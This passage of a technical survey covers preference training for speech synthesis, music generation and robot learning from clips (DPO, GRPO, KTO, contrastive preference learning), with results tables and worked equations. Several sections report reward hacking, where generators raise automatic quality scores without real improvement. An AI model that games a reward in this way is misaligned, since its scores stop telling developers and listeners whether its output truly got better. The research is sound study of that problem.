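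The table shows how often each model chose the right reading in a test with a female Japanese voice and in a similar test with the Chinese character 行, which can be pronounced *xíng* or *háng*.

| Method | Training data | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 68.3% | 64.5% |
| DPO | Pairs | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| KTO | Pairs | 65.4% | 71.2% |
| TKTO | Pairs | 68.1% | 74.6% |
| KTO | Single recordings | 93.3% | 83.2% |
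| TKTO | Single recordings | 94.9% | 89.8% |

In Japanese, nearly all the improvement came from using single recordings, which gave the model 9,000 examples instead of 1,500 pairs. The token weights added less than two points in Japanese and almost seven in Chinese. Supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 good Japanese recordings left accuracy at 67.4%, so the model apparently needed the bad examples too. Each test covered only one word, so it is unclear how well the method would handle the thousands of ambiguous words in normal text.

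### When winners become less likely

A model's own readings may all be flawed, so one option is to use recordings from a better speaker as winners. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested this in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, with recordings by human readers and by Qwen3-TTS, a stronger speech model, as winners and recordings by the model in training as losers. Because the model's likelihood can be computed exactly, they could also measure how training changed the probability of the experts' recordings and of the original model's own.

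The table gives their results for CosyVoice, a model with 300 million parameters, on two English test sets. The last two columns show the average change in log-probability per token. APO-zero is an alternative to DPO that scores winners and losers separately instead of using only the gap between them.

| Winners and method | WER, LibriTTS | WER, SEED | Expert's recordings | Model's own recordings |
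|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.87% | 4.27% | 0 | 0 |
| Human, DPO | 4.59% | 6.33% | −0.35 | −1.45 |
| Human, APO-zero | 3.73% | 3.70% | +0.08 | −0.52 |
| Qwen3-TTS, DPO | 3.27% | 2.60% | −0.32 | −1.40 |
| Qwen3-TTS, APO-zero | 3.32% | 2.65% | +0.15 | −0.56 |

Under DPO, the winners became less likely with both experts. A change of −0.35 means that a typical token in a human recording was about 70% as likely as before. The losers' tokens fell much further, to about 23% of their previous likelihood, so the gap widened, as the loss requires. Winners can therefore become less likely even when the likelihoods are exact, so the rising winner error in diffusion models is not merely a side effect of using a surrogate.

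The two DPO runs changed the likelihoods by nearly the same amounts, but the speech became easier to transcribe with Qwen3-TTS as the expert and harder to transcribe with human recordings. The probabilities of all possible recordings add up to one, so if winners and losers both become less likely, other recordings must become more likely, and the preference pairs don't directly determine which ones. The model apparently moved toward clear speech that was in neither set in the Qwen3-TTS run, and toward worse speech in the run with human recordings.

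Raising the winners' likelihood doesn't guarantee better speech either. In GPT-SoVITS, the other model that Vu and colleagues trained, APO-zero raised the likelihood of human recordings by 0.14 per token, but WER on LibriTTS rose from 9.50% to 11.78%. As with Diffusion-DPO, the only way to tell whether training has helped is to test newly generated output.

The reason human recordings made worse winners is less certain. CosyVoice must convert a recording to its own tokens before learning from it, and the human recordings lost most of their WER advantage in the conversion. Speech from Qwen3-TTS kept most of its advantage, with a WER of 2.7% before conversion and 2.9% after.

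Vu and colleagues also tried introducing the expert's recordings gradually. They first used winners that began with the expert's tokens and ended with the model's own continuation, then switched to complete expert recordings. This reduced the harm from human recordings under DPO, lowering WER on LibriTTS from 4.59% to 4.26%, but it removed the benefit of Qwen3-TTS, raising WER from 3.27% to 4.27%.

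The choice of $\beta$ mattered even more. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 with human recordings raised DPO's WER on LibriTTS to 29.8%, while APO-zero's stayed at 3.8%. This difference is too large to dismiss as noise, though the smaller ones may be, because the main results are single estimates without significance tests.

### Word error rate as a reward

GRPO needs no pairs, because it can use WER or CER as a reward and compare several readings of the same text. But these error rates only measure whether a recognizer transcribes the words correctly, so flat, careful speech can get a full reward. The model may then gradually lose its prosody, the variation in pitch, rhythm and emphasis that makes speech sound natural.

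Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, report exactly this for a Korean call-centre voice. Their reward combines CER with the recognizer's negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is low when the recognizer finds the speech easy to transcribe. They convert both to scores between 0 and 1, $U_c$ and $U_\ell$, and combine them as

$$R=\frac{1}{0.6/U_c+0.4/U_\ell}$$

This is a weighted harmonic mean, which pulls the reward toward the lower score. With scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the reward is 0.68, while an ordinary weighted average would give 0.74.

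Twenty-seven people compared anonymous recordings and chose the one with more natural pitch and flow. Shin and colleagues turned the 596 votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Model | CER | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
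| DPO, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

GRPO produced the lowest error rate but also the lowest listener rating. On the usual Elo scale, the 396-point gap means that listeners would prefer the original model about 91% of the time. Measured pitch also varied less after GRPO. Adding speaker similarity to the reward did not restore the prosody, and the resulting model had a character error rate of 43% because it often failed to end its recordings. Listeners still rated this model above the monotone version.

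Each DPO round used 200 new human preference pairs. Only the second round scored higher than the original model, by a margin that would mean winning about 56% of comparisons, and all three rounds had a higher CER than the original. Shin and colleagues conclude that human preferences restore natural prosody. DPO clearly did less damage than GRPO here, but the evidence that it improved the speech is weak.

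The flattening looks real in this experiment but may not generalize. The test covered one voice and 50 sentences, and the question directed listeners' attention to pitch. Every GRPO run also rewarded low NLL, which may favour predictable speech more strongly than CER does, so the result does not show that CER alone causes the flattening. *EmphTTS* (2026) cites the finding as a reason to add a separate emphasis reward to GRPO.

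Other developers have tried adding rewards for the missing qualities. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) trains a reward model to distinguish recorded from generated speech by speaking style, and combines it with a pronunciation reward to limit reward hacking. *M5-TTS* (2026) adds rewards for pauses and speaker similarity. It also locates each wrong character in the text and applies the penalty only to the codec frames where the model spoke that character.

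### Speech models that use flow matching

Some speech generators use flow matching for the entire recording, so they need a source of randomness before GRPO can work. F5R-TTS, a text-to-speech system from 2025, has the network predict a mean $\mu_\theta$ and a standard deviation $s_\theta$ for the velocity instead of a single value. A velocity $v$ drawn from this Gaussian has the log-density

$$\log p_\theta(v)=-\frac{(v-\mu_\theta)^2}{2s_\theta^2}-\log s_\theta+\text{constant}$$

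which gives GRPO the probability it needs. Suppose the mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the draw is 0.6. If the recording turns out well, training moves the mean toward 0.6, as in DDPO, but it also increases the standard deviation, because the draw was farther away than one standard deviation. A good recording with a draw of 0.42 would decrease it. The model can thus learn how much to explore, whereas Flow-GRPO's developers set the noise level by hand.

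*FLOWSE-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a speech enhancement model, which recovers clean speech from noisy recordings. It uses Flow-GRPO's noisy sampler and leaves the network's design unchanged. The model generates ten versions of each recording, with random noise added at only two early denoising steps. Training on all steps made the reward rise more slowly.

Wang and colleagues used three rewards: DNSMOS, which automatically estimates audio quality; speaker similarity; and SpeechBERTScore, which compares the content with that of the clean recording. When they optimized DNSMOS alone, it rose from 3.36 to 3.59 in about 1,500 steps, which they considered implausible and a sign of reward hacking. Optimizing either of the other two alone lowered DNSMOS.

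They then divided each reward by its standard deviation and optimized a weighted sum. On test recordings without echo, all three scores improved: DNSMOS from 3.37 to 3.55, speaker similarity from 88.9 to 90.4 and SpeechBERTScore from 86.4 to 86.7. So raising one score no longer lowered another. But a DNSMOS of 3.55 is not far below the value they found implausible, and all three test scores were also training rewards. Confirming that the audio improved would take a listening test.

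*JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) uses DiffusionNFT, with word error rate (WER) and speaker similarity as rewards. The training texts deliberately repeat words, phrases and clauses. Speech models easily lose their place in such texts, so they make more of the errors that the reward can correct.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript can hide even a wrong pronunciation. A recognizer that writes normal Japanese may produce 辛い for both *karai* and *tsurai*, which gives a CER of zero either way. *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (2026) therefore uses a recognizer that writes kana, the Japanese characters for sounds. The reward is

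$$r=1-\tanh(\alpha\,e)$$

where $e$ is the error rate in kana and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the reward falls. The sentence "This work is hard" has ten kana in Japanese, and reading *karai* for *tsurai* gets one of them wrong. With $\alpha=5$, the reward drops from 1 to 0.54. *SwanVoice* (2026) does something similar for Chinese with a recognizer that writes individual speech sounds and tones.

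These rewards still measure only which sounds the model produced. Speech models have also become so accurate that the remaining errors are a poor measure of quality. In the test JoyVoice used, human recordings had a CER of 1.26% in Chinese and a WER of 2.14% in English, both higher than JoyVoice's after DPO. This is presumably because the people spoke in ways that are harder to transcribe automatically, not because they misread more words than the model. Training a model to lower its WER can therefore steer it away from speaking like them.

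*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with human choices between recordings of the same text. A speech recognizer transcribed 72% of the recordings from four commercial systems without error. When two recordings differed in word error rate, listeners preferred the one with the lower rate no more often than chance.

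Networks that predict listeners' ratings can fail to identify which recording people prefer when both have few audible flaws. UTMOS-v2, which Voxtral's developers used to choose winners, matched listeners' preferences on 90% of pairs in a collection of older systems with audible flaws. For the four commercial systems it matched them on 53%, about as often as a rule that always picks the longer recording. It could still detect added noise or a shifted pitch in clean recordings because it had learned to recognize damage, but the commercial systems' recordings had little damage to detect.

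The listeners also found the task hard. Where a clear majority preferred one recording, 76% of listeners agreed with that majority. But when Asonitis and colleagues randomly split the 15 listeners for each pair into two halves, the halves chose the same winner only 53% of the time.

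## How are music generators trained on listeners' preferences?

A request for music has no single right answer, whereas a speech developer can check a recording against its script. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "upbeat workout music", which could mean a retro guitar solo or a techno track. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) adds that taste varies with culture, age and personal history, and that music for dancing serves a different purpose from background music. Music also has structure on several time scales, from rhythms shorter than a second to the form of a whole piece, so a listener can notice distortion in a ten-second clip but can't tell whether the piece ever reaches a chorus.

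A song should be enjoyable, the singer should sing the requested words, and the style should fit the prompt. One song can be better than another in one of these respects and worse in a different one, so a single preference label may hide a trade-off.

### MusicRL

Cideron and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the first large study of preference training for music. They started from MusicLM, an autoregressive model that generates 30-second clips as audio tokens, and trained it with an ordinary policy gradient, a learned baseline and a KL penalty. This training needed only captions, because reward models scored the generated clips.

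Two of the rewards were automatic. The first measured text adherence with MuLan, a network that turns captions and audio into vectors. It was the cosine similarity between the caption's vector and the audio's, averaged over three ten-second segments. The second came from a network that predicts how people would rate a clip's sound quality from 1 to 5. The raters who supplied its training data were told to judge only the sound and ignore the music.

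The third reward came from the public's preferences. Google put MusicLM in a web app that produced two 20-second clips for each prompt, and users could give a trophy to their favourite, with no instructions about what to value. The researchers discarded choices by users who had not listened to both clips, then fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to the remaining 300,000 preference pairs.

This reward model correctly predicted only 60% of held-out choices. Much of the difficulty seems to come from the choices themselves, because the researchers also agreed with the users 60% of the time when they judged 156 of the pairs. They cite an agreement rate of 73–77% for text summaries.

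Cideron and colleagues trained MusicRL-R on the two automatic rewards and MusicRL-U on the user reward. They then trained MusicRL-R further on the user reward to produce MusicRL-RU. Experienced listeners compared the models on 101 prompts, with three ratings per prompt. The win rates leave out ties.

| Model | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MusicRL-R | MusicLM | 83% |
| MusicRL-U | MusicLM | 74% |
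| MusicRL-RU | MusicLM | 87% |
| MusicRL-RU | MusicRL-R | 66% |
| MusicRL-RU | MusicRL-U | 62% |

A reward model with 60% accuracy can still produce a 74% win rate because its mistakes on individual pairs partly cancel over many updates, leaving an average direction that is still useful. But its scores overstated the progress. They rose from −1.5 to more than 1.5 during training, and under the Bradley-Terry model a gap of 3 would mean a win rate of 95%. This comparison is rough, since the raters were not the app's users and the researchers did not necessarily pick the checkpoint with the highest score.

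The user reward was also easy to over-optimize. Problems appeared in fewer than 2,000 training steps, while the automatic rewards took about 10,000 steps to optimize. Cideron and colleagues suggest this is why using the rewards in sequence worked better than using all three at once.

### What the users were choosing

The clip with the higher MuLan score was the users' favourite only 51.6% of the time, and removing the caption from the reward model's input did not noticeably lower its accuracy. The clip with the higher sound-quality score was the favourite slightly more often, 53.3% of the time. The reward model's accuracy fell from 60% to 56% when it was given only three to five seconds of each clip, although a few seconds should be enough to judge sound quality.

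Cideron and colleagues conclude that text adherence and sound quality explain only part of what people like. Their evidence does not show that listeners are indifferent to the prompt, because both clips in a pair came from the same model and prompt and may often have fitted it about equally well. A user who asked for techno would probably react differently if one of the clips were a waltz.

The final raters, however, had instructions to consider the prompt, the sound quality and the overall appeal. This may have favoured MusicRL-R, since its rewards measured the first two.

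### Three systems from 2026

Newer systems generate whole songs with vocals, and their developers often use DPO. The table compares the systems from *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), *LeVo 2* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The musicality scores are out of 10 but come from two scales that are not comparable.

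| | StepAudio 3 Music | LeVo 2 | WanSong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Autoregressive, with a flow-matching decoder | Autoregressive, with a diffusion decoder | Flow matching |
| Preference data | About 2,000 expert-ranked pairs | Automatically ranked songs for 310,000 lyrics | Human comparisons for each quality |
| Objective | DPO | Offline DPO, then semi-online DPO | DPO, then direct reward gradients |
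| Musicality before and after | 5.64 → 5.75 (automatic score) | 5.02 → 5.37 (professional listeners) | No separate measurement |

For StepAudio 3 Music, Feng and colleagues made four combinations of caption and lyrics from each of about 500 prompts. The model generated four songs for every combination, about 8,000 in all. Music experts ranked the songs in each group on musicality, melody and harmony, fit to the request, singing and sound quality. The two songs in each group with the largest preference gap became the winner and the loser.

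DPO on these pairs improved all five automatic scores relative to the supervised model. The similarity between caption and music, for example, rose from 0.416 to 0.447. This comparison isolates the preference stage, but the gains are small and Feng and colleagues report no listening test for them. The musicality score comes from SongBench, an automatic judge that they had also used to select the supervised training data.

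It is unclear whether listeners would notice a SongBench gain of 0.11. The commercial system Suno V5 scores about 0.11 higher on SongBench musicality than its successor, V5.5, but voters on Artificial Analysis Music Arena, a blind listening leaderboard, prefer V5.5. The two tests use different prompts and lyrics, so the disagreement doesn't prove SongBench wrong, but a gap of that size is weak evidence by itself. StepAudio 3 Music was rated 1105 on a preliminary version of the leaderboard, between Suno V5 and V5.5. That rating is independent of the developers, but it applies to the finished system and doesn't show what DPO contributed.

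For LeVo 2, Lei and colleagues mostly replaced human ranking with an automatic judge trained on 11,717 generated songs. They first used it to pick the top 0.5% of songs in each category for supervised training, then ran offline DPO to improve control over lyrics and style. For DPO, they paired a losing song that had wrong, missing or invented words with a winning song that had no such errors, was more musical and fitted the prompt at least as well.

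The semi-online stage concentrated on musicality. A copy of the model generated ten songs for each new set of lyrics and received the latest weights every 100 steps. This kept the training data close to what the current model would produce, with less computation than generating new songs for every update. From each group, Lei and colleagues took the pair with the largest musicality gap, as long as the winner had the right words and fitted the prompt better.

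They also ignored small gaps in the judge's scores. The minimum gap was 0.2 in the semi-online stage and 0.5 for musicality pairs in the offline stage. Experts agreed with the judge 73% of the time at a gap of 0.2 and 90% of the time at a gap of 0.5.

Twenty music professionals from outside the project rated 200 songs from each version of the model. The musicality rating was 4.61 after pretraining, 5.02 after supervised training, 5.12 after offline DPO and 5.37 after semi-online DPO. Supervised training on carefully chosen songs raised the rating slightly more than the two DPO stages did together. Offline DPO mainly helped with the lyrics, reducing the phoneme error rate (WER calculated on speech sounds) from 10.6% to 9.2%.

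Alibaba's WanSong is a flow-matching model with about 25 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues collected human comparisons of musicality, lyric accuracy and fit to the prompt, and trained a separate reward model for each. They then trained WanSong with DPO, followed by reward feedback learning (ReFL), which backpropagates the reward model's gradient directly into the generator.

Chen and colleagues use DPO first to shape a song's structure and then ReFL to refine the result, because the two methods act on different parts of the denoising process. DPO can train at every noise level, including the high levels where a song gets its overall structure. But a preference pair gives an imprecise signal, because it does not specify how either song should change. ReFL's gradient is more precise, but the method works only at low noise levels, so it tends to improve details. Chen and colleagues also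 consider ReFL easier to hack.

The argument fits image researchers' findings about early and late denoising steps. It is untested for WanSong, because the ablations cover audio compression and include no runs with either method alone or with the order reversed.

WanSong's apparent lead over its rivals depends heavily on which judge model scores the songs. On the developers' musicality judge, WanSong scored 5.49 and Suno V5.5 scored 4.31. On SongBench, WanSong scored 6.17 for musicality and Suno V5.5 scored 5.99, while Suno V5 tied with WanSong. Chen and colleagues argue that the public judges were trained on too few songs to be reliable, whereas theirs was trained on 80,000. That concern is reasonable, but a judge from the same team may favor the same qualities as the reward models used to train WanSong.

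Lyric error rates are also hard to compare between reports. Suno V5 had a rate of 12.4% in Lei and colleagues' test but 22.8% in Chen and colleagues' test, which used a similar measure.

### Training for several qualities at once

The simplest approach is to add the rewards, which works if they do not conflict much. In MusicRL, training on sound quality alone raised the quality score from 3.5 to 4.6 and the MuLan score from 0.58 to 0.61. Training on MuLan alone raised the scores to 4.1 and 0.71. Training on the combined reward raised them to 4.4 and 0.71, keeping most of both gains.

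Preference pairs can contradict each other outright. Suppose song A is catchier than song B but skips a line. A pair about musicality makes A the winner, and a pair about lyrics makes B the winner. If DPO trains on both pairs and $m$ is the margin in favour of A, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is lowest at $m=0$, where the two labels cancel out and the model's relative preference between the songs is the same as the reference model's.

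One way around this is to train a separate model for each quality and merge them afterwards. Bhosale, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, report that the developers of HeartMuLa, an open song generator, did this for style, lyric clarity and sound quality. Each model learned from its own preference dataset with DPO, and a linear merge combined their parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

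Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, musicality training raises it to 1.20, and lyrics training lowers it to 0.90. Merging the two models with equal weights gives 1.05, which keeps a quarter of the change from musicality training and moves in the wrong direction for lyrics. Merging therefore does not remove the conflict, although developers can try different merging weights without retraining.

Accounts of HeartMuLa differ. Lei and colleagues describe its method as mixed training, in which one model learns from all the preference datasets together. They contrast it with the first version of LeVo, which used interpolation to combine several preference objectives within DPO. Bhosale and colleagues say that method optimizes all the objectives jointly without retraining.

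Lei and colleagues compared these strategies, starting each from the same supervised model. The professionals rated musicality, and Gemini, Google's general model, scored how well the genre fitted the prompt, both out of 10.

| Training after the supervised stage | Musicality | Genre fit | Phoneme error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 5.65 | 10.59% |
| Offline DPO for musicality | 5.23 | 5.59 | 11.41% |
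| Offline DPO for lyrics | 4.77 | 5.54 | 8.98% |
| Offline DPO for prompt fit | 4.71 | 6.12 | 10.63% |
| Mixed training | 4.91 | 5.70 | 10.13% |
| Interpolation | 5.17 | 5.75 | 9.93% |
| Semi-online DPO for musicality | 5.29 | 5.23 | 11.68% |
| Offline DPO for control, then offline DPO for musicality | 5.21 | 5.87 | 9.42% |
| Offline DPO for control, then semi-online DPO for musicality | 5.37 | 5.91 | 9.22% |

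Training for lyrics or prompt fit made the songs less enjoyable, and training for musicality made the lyrics less accurate. Training for a mix of these goals improved control a little but left musicality lower than before training.

Training in stages did better than interpolation, but staging explains only part of the gain. With offline data in both stages, musicality was 5.21, which is hard to tell apart from interpolation's 5.17 because each rating has a margin of error of up to 0.05. Using fresh songs in the second stage raised musicality to 5.37. The stages seem to matter more for control, since both staged versions had better genre fit and fewer lyric errors than interpolation.

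This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished systems because the starting model was the same and the professionals did not help develop it. But the evidence still comes from the developers of the winning method, who implemented the rival strategies themselves. A second stage also adds training, which may account for some of the improvement.

Some musical qualities need no learned judge. Bhosale and colleagues train VIBE, which generates background music for videos, with DiffusionNFT and a sum of several rewards. Learned judges score musicality and the fit to the text and video, while a program measures tempo and key. If the prompt asks for $b^*$ beats per minute and the program measures $b$, the tempo reward is

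$$r_{\text{tempo}}=\exp\Big(-\frac{(b-b^*)^2}{2\sigma_b^2}\Big)$$

With a tolerance $\sigma_b$ of 10, a request for 120 beats per minute and a measurement of 110 give a reward of 0.61. Tempo detectors often report half or double the true speed, so the program also tries $2b$ and $b/2$ and takes the highest reward. This means a piece that really plays at 60 also earns the full reward, even though the request was for 120.

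### How well do automatic judges agree with listeners?

Most developers cannot collect 300,000 human choices, so they rely on automatic judges. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an open judge trained on about 17,500 human-rated pairs of clips from four public collections. The judge adds a small network to existing audio and text encoders and gives each clip a single score. On 2,035 held-out pairs without ties, it scored the clip people preferred higher 71% of the time.

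TuneJury's accuracy varied widely around that average, depending on the gap between a pair's two scores. It was right only 46% of the time, no better than guessing, when the scores were within 0.13 of each other, but 97% of the time when they differed by at least 2.64. A developer can therefore get more reliable training pairs by keeping only those with a large gap, as LeVo 2's developers did with their own judge.

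Kim and colleagues also compared TuneJury with five other judges on two outside collections of human choices.

| Judge | Music Arena (1,340 pairs) | CMI-Pref (500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| SongEval-RM | 73.9% | 72.4% |
| CMI-RM | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| TuneJury | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| MuQ-Eval | 67.6% | 66.0% |
| Audiobox-Aesthetics | 67.4% | 71.6% |
| PAM | 67.1% | 66.4% |

CMI-RM's score on CMI-Pref can't be compared fairly with the others, because CMI-RM was trained on data from the same collection. On Music Arena, the sampling error is about two percentage points either way, so the top three scores are nearly indistinguishable.

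These judges may already match listeners' choices nearly as often as varied taste allows. Two of TuneJury's developers judged 30 Music Arena pairs without seeing the votes, and agreed with the voters on 19 and 21 of them, or 63% and 70%. They agreed with each other on 26. But with only 30 pairs, the 63% and 70% could each be off by about 17 points.

The accuracy figures may also overstate how useful the judges are for training. Voters in Music Arena compare songs from different systems, while DPO and GRPO usually compare outputs of one model, which are probably more alike and so harder to rank. MusicRL's reward model reached 60% accuracy on this harder kind of pair.

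TuneJury is much better at judging musicality than fit to the prompt. On clips that people had rated separately for musicality and text fit, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the musicality ratings and 0.25 with the text-fit ratings. This may be because two of its four training collections did not ask people to judge text fit. Removing the prompt from its input made no significant difference on the held-out pairs. TuneJury also underrated real recordings. Listeners rated them above the output of four generators, but TuneJury ranked them third of the five sources.

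A judge's scores can also be systematically too high or too low for a generator that is new to it. Kim and colleagues correct this by adjusting the scores for each new system, which takes about 4% of the new human data that retraining would need. A generator changes with every update during preference training, so it too is in effect a new system.

Using TuneJury as a reward had mixed results. Kim and colleagues adjusted the starting noise of two open generators to raise its score. For TangoFlux, which started with a low score, the audio also moved closer to a collection of real music and matched the prompts better. For SAO-small, which started higher, the score rose from 0.16 to 0.40, but the audio moved further from the real music, a common sign of reward hacking. In another test, they repeatedly fine-tuned a third generator on its own highest-scoring clips. Its TuneJury score fell from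 round to round, and by the third round it was below the original model's score.

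## What does a preference between two robot behaviours tell a learner?

People usually judge songs or sentences by comparing complete outputs for the same prompt, but they often judge robots by comparing short clips of movement that start in different situations. One clip may look better because the robot acted well, started in a good position, or was lucky, and the label alone does not show which.

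### Learning a reward from short clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used preference training on simulated robots and Atari players before it took its present form on language models. While the policy practises, a program selects pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. These choices train a reward network, and the policy trains on the rewards that network predicts, as in later RLHF.

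The network gives a reward $\hat r$ to each observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$, and the Bradley-Terry model compares the totals for clips A and B:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{A}\hat r(o_t,a_t)-\sum_{B}\hat r(o_t,a_t)\Big)$$

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The policy failed to pass the first level of Qbert, where short clips can be confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the policy beat the standard algorithm trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars.

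Each comparison took three to five seconds, and an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward function, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour. But each result with human labels comes from a single run, and the researchers gave the backflip feedback themselves.

The learner needed new labels throughout training. In a test with automatic labels collected only at the start, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

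### More reward or better decisions?

The formula above assumes that people prefer the clip that collected more reward, a quantity called its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip whose actions were closer to optimal. They measure this by regret, the amount of future reward that the robot's actions gave up. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the robot can still earn from state $s$ by acting optimally. In a predictable environment, the regret of a clip is

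$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big[\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

and the probability that a person prefers A is $\sigma(\text{regret}_B-\text{regret}_A)$.

Suppose a gripper moves 1 cm per step, and its reward after each step is the negative of its distance from a target, in centimetres. In clip A, the gripper starts 2 cm from the target and moves away from it. In clip B, it starts 10 cm from the target and moves toward it.

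| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before and after | 2 → 3 cm | 10 → 9 cm |
| Reward in the clip | −3 | −9 |
| Best possible total from the start | −1 | −45 |
| Best possible total after this action | −3 − 3 = −6 | −9 − 36 = −45 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will choose A 99.8% of the time, because A's reward is higher by 6. The regret model predicts that they will choose B 99.3% of the time. If a learner assumes partial return but people judge by regret, it will wrongly conclude from their choice of B that being 9 cm away is better than 3 cm away.

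The two models predict the same preferences if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, so the distinction matters less for ordinary language-model training.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who first learned the rules of a simple delivery game. The average prediction loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, versus 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the choices people made, so regret fits better but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Both models led to near-optimal policies with enough labels, and regret did so more often when labels were scarce. The partial-return model needed an extra batch of clips chosen to help it, and without them its policy did worse than random movement.

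Partial return has another weakness when a task can end early. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the predicted preference between clips of equal length, but it can reverse the goal. Suppose the reward is −1 for each step until the robot reaches its destination, so the best policy is to go there quickly. Adding 2 makes each step's reward 1, and the best policy is then never to arrive. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every task a fixed length, although they did so because an early ending would reveal information about the task.

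In an unpredictable environment, regret depends on an action's expected result. A firm grip that was the best available choice has no regret, even if the cup slips. Labellers who judge by regret must therefore recognize a good decision after a bad outcome, which is harder for people who don't know the task well. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to influence people to judge the way the learner assumes, instead of changing the learner's assumptions to fit people.

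### Contrastive preference learning

Regret is difficult to calculate during training, because $V^*$ changes whenever the estimated reward changes. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid calculating it. They use a form of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for randomness, with weight $\alpha$. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=A^*(s,a)$$

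where $A^*$ is the optimal advantage, which is the negative of an action's regret. Replacing regret with this log-probability gives the loss for contrastive preference learning (CPL):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{\text{winner}}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\alpha\sum_{\text{loser}}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later actions less weight. Training needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. In the gripper example, with $\alpha=1$ and B as the winner, a policy that chooses each action with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. If training raises the probability of B's action to 0.9 and lowers A's to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.11.

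As with DPO, the loss depends only on the gap between the two behaviours' sums, so the policy can drift toward actions that are not in the data. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three actions, where people compare only the first two and prefer each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, although the second mostly takes an action that nobody has judged. To discourage this drift, they multiply the loser's sum by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\alpha=1$, the losses become 0.88 and 1.43, so the policy that stays close to the data now has the lower loss.

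"Contrastive Preference Learning" tested its method, CPL, on six simulated manipulation tasks, using recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. It mainly compared CPL with preference-based implicit Q-learning (P-IQL), which learns a reward and then runs reinforcement learning on stored data. With exact positions as input and sparse labels, CPL did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images and sparse labels, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter of the parameters.

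These labels came from a program that estimated regret, so they matched CPL's assumption about people. The table shows results with real human labels on simulated walking and hopping. The "expert" datasets had 100 comparisons each, and the "replay" datasets had 500 each. Preference Transformer is another method that learns a reward first.

| Method | Walker, expert | Walker, replay | Hopper, expert | Hopper, replay |
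|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-IQL | 99.9 | 71.6 | 88.6 | 60.2 |
| Preference Transformer | 110.2 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 78.9 |
| CPL | 109.2 | 48.3 | 109.1 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because a single person had labelled that dataset using fixed rules, which may not follow regret. Because there were few comparisons, they also had to train a network to predict the person's choices and generate more labels. The evidence for CPL from human labels is therefore much weaker than the evidence from synthetic labels.

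### Why DPO does not carry over unchanged

Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of their approach in which each clip is one action and both clips start from the same state. For longer sequences, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO with each token as a separate action. In a predictable environment, their equations imply that the rewards in a clip add up to

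$$\sum_t r_t=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-V^*(s_{\text{end}})+\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

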